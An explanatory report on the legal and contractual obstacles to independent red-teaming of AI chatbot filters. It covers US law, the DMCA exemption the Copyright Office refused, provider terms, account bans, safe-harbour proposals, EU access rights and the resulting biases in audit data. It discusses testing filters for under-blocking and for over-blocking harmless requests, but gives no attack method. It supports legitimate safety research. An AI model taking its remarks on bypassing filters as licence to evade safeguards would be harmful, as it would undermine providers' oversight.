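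In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, quote the department's definition, which covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way that avoids harm and mainly serves security or safety. Testing whether a filter lets through dangerous instructions might fit this definition, but testing whether it refuses harmless medical questions fits less well, because over-blocking is hard to call a security flaw. Both kinds of auditor benefit from another part of the policy, under which a breach of terms of service is not enough for a charge on its own. But companies can still sue, and the department can change the policy.

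When OpenAI tried to have *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against it dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, as Longpre and colleagues note. OpenAI did not sue the testers, but other researchers could reasonably take the allegation as a warning.

### Copyright and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Violators can be sued, and some wilful violations for profit are crimes. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban "more likely than not" hinders lawful uses, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

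In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a security company, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked the Office to widen the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs, and a group of academics supported them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

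The Register recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed her advice. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, had taken a different view, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

The Register did not dispute the value of the research. Her reasoning, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), starts from causation. The researchers complained of suspended accounts, limits on the number of requests and undocumented changes to models. A provider could do all of this even if section 1201 did not exist, so an exemption would not help. She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything in the legal sense, and considered three kinds of barrier:

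- Accounts. A password is a classic access control. But the researchers described logging in with valid credentials, sometimes on accounts that broke the provider's terms, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention.
- Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Section 1201 protects measures that require a user to supply something, such as a password, to get in. A rate limit only requires the user to wait. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to space out requests.
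- Safety filters, including separate screening programs, hidden instructions and the model's training. None of them asks the user for a key. A nearly unlimited variety of prompts gets an answer without one, so the filters don't control access to the system.

It was also unclear which copyrighted work an auditor would be accessing. Courts had not settled whether copyright protects a model, and a person typing into a chat page may reach only the programs in front of the model. The Register thought any copying involved in the research would probably be fair use.

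The U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning favours the researchers, even though they lost. If a safety filter is not an access control, a provider will struggle to win a section 1201 case against someone who only sent it prompts. A court could still disagree. The Office called the evidence on some of these points thin and considered only provider-hosted services. It also said it was not approving of researchers who open accounts in breach of the terms.

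Film and music companies and other opponents argued that the proposed exemption was too broad and could cover DVD players with AI features. Their stronger objection was that researchers feared the terms of service, and the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), who supported the exemption, conceded in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that it would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

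Petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has grouped them into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for good-faith security research should remain in place. In the previous round, the Hacking Policy Council told the Office that this exemption might not cover tests for bias or other harms unrelated to security.

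Anyone who seeks an AI exemption will have to show that section 1201 itself is stopping research. That is hard to document, because a researcher who drops a project on a lawyer's advice rarely leaves a public record and may not know which of several laws worried the lawyer most.

### What the contracts allow

Conduct that is lawful under the CFAA can still breach a contract, and a provider suing for breach doesn't have to prove hacking. LinkedIn spent years trying to stop the company hiQ from collecting data from public profiles. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that this collection probably did not violate the CFAA. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. An academic might fare better, because hiQ was a business that sold what it collected.

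AI providers' terms often forbid the basic steps of an audit. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use barred users from extracting output automatically, reverse engineering the models and bypassing safety measures. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms barred bots and scripts except through an API key. Google's policy on generative AI, revised in December 2024, prohibited circumventing safety filters but allowed Google to make exceptions for scientific purposes.

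An auditor who sends ordinary questions by hand and counts the refusals might break none of these rules. Automating the chat page breaks the rule on automated access, even if the questions are harmless. A test for under-blocking can break the rule on safety measures even if a person types each prompt.

Some companies make promises to researchers. Longpre and colleagues and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of their proposal, quote the following policies as they stood in March 2024:

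| Company | Wording | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Which tests count, and whether non-academics qualify |
| Cohere | Permits "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" | Whether Cohere would refrain from suing, since it made no explicit legal promise |
| Meta and Anthropic | They "reserve final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith" | Whether a researcher who followed the rules would be protected |

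The promises from Meta and Anthropic covered only traditional security problems, such as someone getting into another user's account. They did not cover a filter that let dangerous instructions through.

The image service Midjourney had the most threatening language in its terms. It warned users who knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". An auditor checking whether Midjourney's filter blocks copyrighted characters has to ask for them, and could worry about being treated as an infringer.

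### Closed accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, an artist was investigating whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open another account.

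These are anecdotes from people who knew one another, so they can't show how often a test leads to a ban. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They also note that their discussions left out researchers who had been deterred from testing at all.

Many researchers use the same account for audits and other work, so one provocative test may get them banned and disrupt several unrelated projects. Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules, and the reviewers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

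Even if a court found that an auditor had broken no law, the provider could still refuse to accept the auditor as a customer.

### Two disputes with social media companies

Social media researchers had earlier faced both demands to stop their work and account suspensions. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020 and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. It said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research, but Facebook could still cut off the team's access without suing.

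In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that later tested ten chatbots, over its reports about hate speech on the site. X alleged that the group had collected posts in breach of the site's terms and had used another organisation's login to get data. It blamed the reports for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The contract claim failed because the losses came from what the group published, not from how it collected the posts. The CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm the law requires. X appealed.

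On that reasoning, an AI provider could not recover damages if an audit made its filter look bad and it lost business as a result. It could still claim for losses that the testing itself caused, such as those from an overloaded server. Even an auditor who expects to win has to pay a lawyer, which is easier for a campaign group with donors than for a doctoral student.

### Why providers restrict testing

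The rules exist mainly to deter misuse. An auditor who tests for under-blocking sends the same requests as an attacker, and a provider that sees only the requests can't tell the two apart. If it exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would make the same claim. The Knight First Amendment Institute acknowledges in its summary that this is the main difficulty in protecting researchers' accounts.

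Privacy is a stronger reason to deny auditors data than to stop them from running tests. An auditor who sends made-up prompts doesn't see other people's conversations, but one who is given filter logs might. Facebook's privacy argument had some basis because the volunteers' browsers could display material about other people, although the project was designed to collect ads.

Supporting outside researchers also takes computing power for automated testing and staff time to review applications for special access. Longpre and colleagues suspect that some companies had a backlog because they assigned few staff to these reviews. Researchers who knew employees seemed to get access more easily, and others sometimes received no reply.

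Klyman and colleagues report that some companies liked the idea of protecting researchers but their lawyers were wary, and that several said they would not change their policies until a government required them to.

Safety testing can add risk, although Klyman and colleagues also argue that it does not, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A published method can reach people who would not have found it themselves, possibly before the provider has fixed the flaw. Longpre and colleagues' proposal therefore requires researchers to keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The better argument for allowing testing is that a ban stops people who obey terms of service and has little effect on attackers.

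### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose one safe harbour against lawsuits and another against account closure, because a provider that had only promised not to sue could still close a researcher's account.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue, treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and waive any terms of service that forbid it. In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

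The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and it would offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits decide who gets access, to separate researchers from attackers. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the provider could trace misuse to that organisation and hold it responsible. This would spare the provider the work of judging every applicant. But the provider could choose only a few friendly partners, and freelancers and small campaign groups might find no organisation willing to vouch for them. API keys would also be of little use for auditing the chat page.

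A company can't exempt an auditor from criminal law. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so an auditor who wants to test whether an image service blocks them needs the government to grant legal protection.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. The proposal's clearest effect so far is that OpenAI widened its legal protection after reading a draft of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concludes that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. That brief draws on the 2024 review of company policies, so it is not independent evidence that the policies were unchanged in 2025.

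In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made set of commitments for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms. They also agree to support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work (SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026)). The launch report names no company that had adopted it.

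The framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model and adopts the safe harbour. The bank has promised not to sue an auditor who tests its chatbot, but the model's provider has made no such promise, and the provider's filters may be the ones that respond to the auditor's prompts. If the provider objects to those prompts, it might suspend the bank. The commitments SiliconANGLE lists also don't include keeping researchers' accounts open, so the framework is closer to Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbour than to their technical one.

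Congress could require such protections. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act contained a safe harbour for social media research, but Klyman and colleagues thought it probably excluded the major AI services and asked Congress to extend it to them.

### Access rights in the European Union

Once the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine with more than 45 million EU users, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The Commission has enforced the public-data duty at least once, when it fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers.

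Stanusch and colleagues find it uncertain how far this law applies to chatbots, because it defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, whereas a chatbot's filter often blocks text that the company's own model wrote. The law applies most clearly to a chatbot inside a designated search engine, such as Copilot in Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but a service takes on the extra duties only when the Commission designates it.

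Even for a covered chatbot, the right to public data would yield little, because conversations are private. The right to internal data could be much more useful, because a vetted researcher could ask how often a filter blocked election questions in each EU language, without having to choose representative prompts. The request would have to concern a systemic risk, so a study of whether a chatbot is too cautious about cooking with alcohol would probably not qualify.

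Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. The Commission can fine providers that refuse access. Independent auditors can't use these powers themselves, although the Commission could appoint them. Stanusch and colleagues point out that the Act does not address content moderation or freedom of expression. The Commission is therefore more likely to investigate a filter that lets dangerous material through than one that blocks too much.

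Individuals in the EU can also use data protection law, as Mosnar's team did to check its TikTok bots. A person who has tested a chatbot from an ordinary account can request the personal data the provider holds about them. If the response included a risk score or a record of blocked messages, it could help explain why that account got different answers. However, the provider may withhold some of this data to protect its security.

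### How the rules affect the evidence

Terms of service that ban automation keep samples small. Some researchers get permission to use a special API, but Stanusch and colleagues describe such access as rare. Others can build their own software to operate the chat page or enter prompts by hand. If opening a new conversation, pasting a prompt and saving the answer takes one minute, running 300 prompts ten times each takes 50 hours. Few teams will do that, so audits of chat pages tend to run each prompt only once or twice, which leaves their results least certain for prompts whose answers vary most between runs.

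Many researchers test the API instead, because they can automate it without breaking the terms. They may then describe the result as a finding about the chatbot, although the two interfaces can give different answers. Testing open-weight models carries even less legal risk, and the auditor needs no account that the provider could close. Longpre and colleagues found that research concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models, the latter partly for this reason. But a downloaded model comes without its provider's outer filters, so testing it reveals less about them than testing the API or the chatbot.

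An account closure can also distort a rate. Suppose an auditor sends prompts in random order, and the provider closes the account at the third block, after 60 prompts. The obvious estimate is 3/60, or 5%. That is too high on average, because the test always ends on a block. If closure comes at block number k, after n prompts, an unbiased estimate is

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

which here gives 2/59, or about 3.4%. The correction assumes that the blocks themselves triggered the closure and that the results are independent. It also depends on the random order. If the auditor had started with the mildest prompts, the 60 results would say little about the severe ones, and no formula could repair that.

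Fear of reprisals also affects what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study milder attacks rather than dangerous ones, and text rather than images, because images look worse when published. Many researchers wait until someone else has tested a provider without being punished, then copy that study's methods. A dozen similar audits may therefore miss the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen independently designed audits.

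Auditors never publish some results, or share them only with a few trusted colleagues. Suppose 40 teams test a filter and 20 find a serious failure. If half of those 20 don't publish for fear of losing their accounts, while every team with a clean result does, readers see failures in 10 of 30 audits instead of 20 of 40. Published audits could also overstate the failure rate, because failures attract more attention than clean results. Auditors can make these gaps visible by registering a study before running it and later reporting which tests they dropped and whether a provider's rules were the reason.
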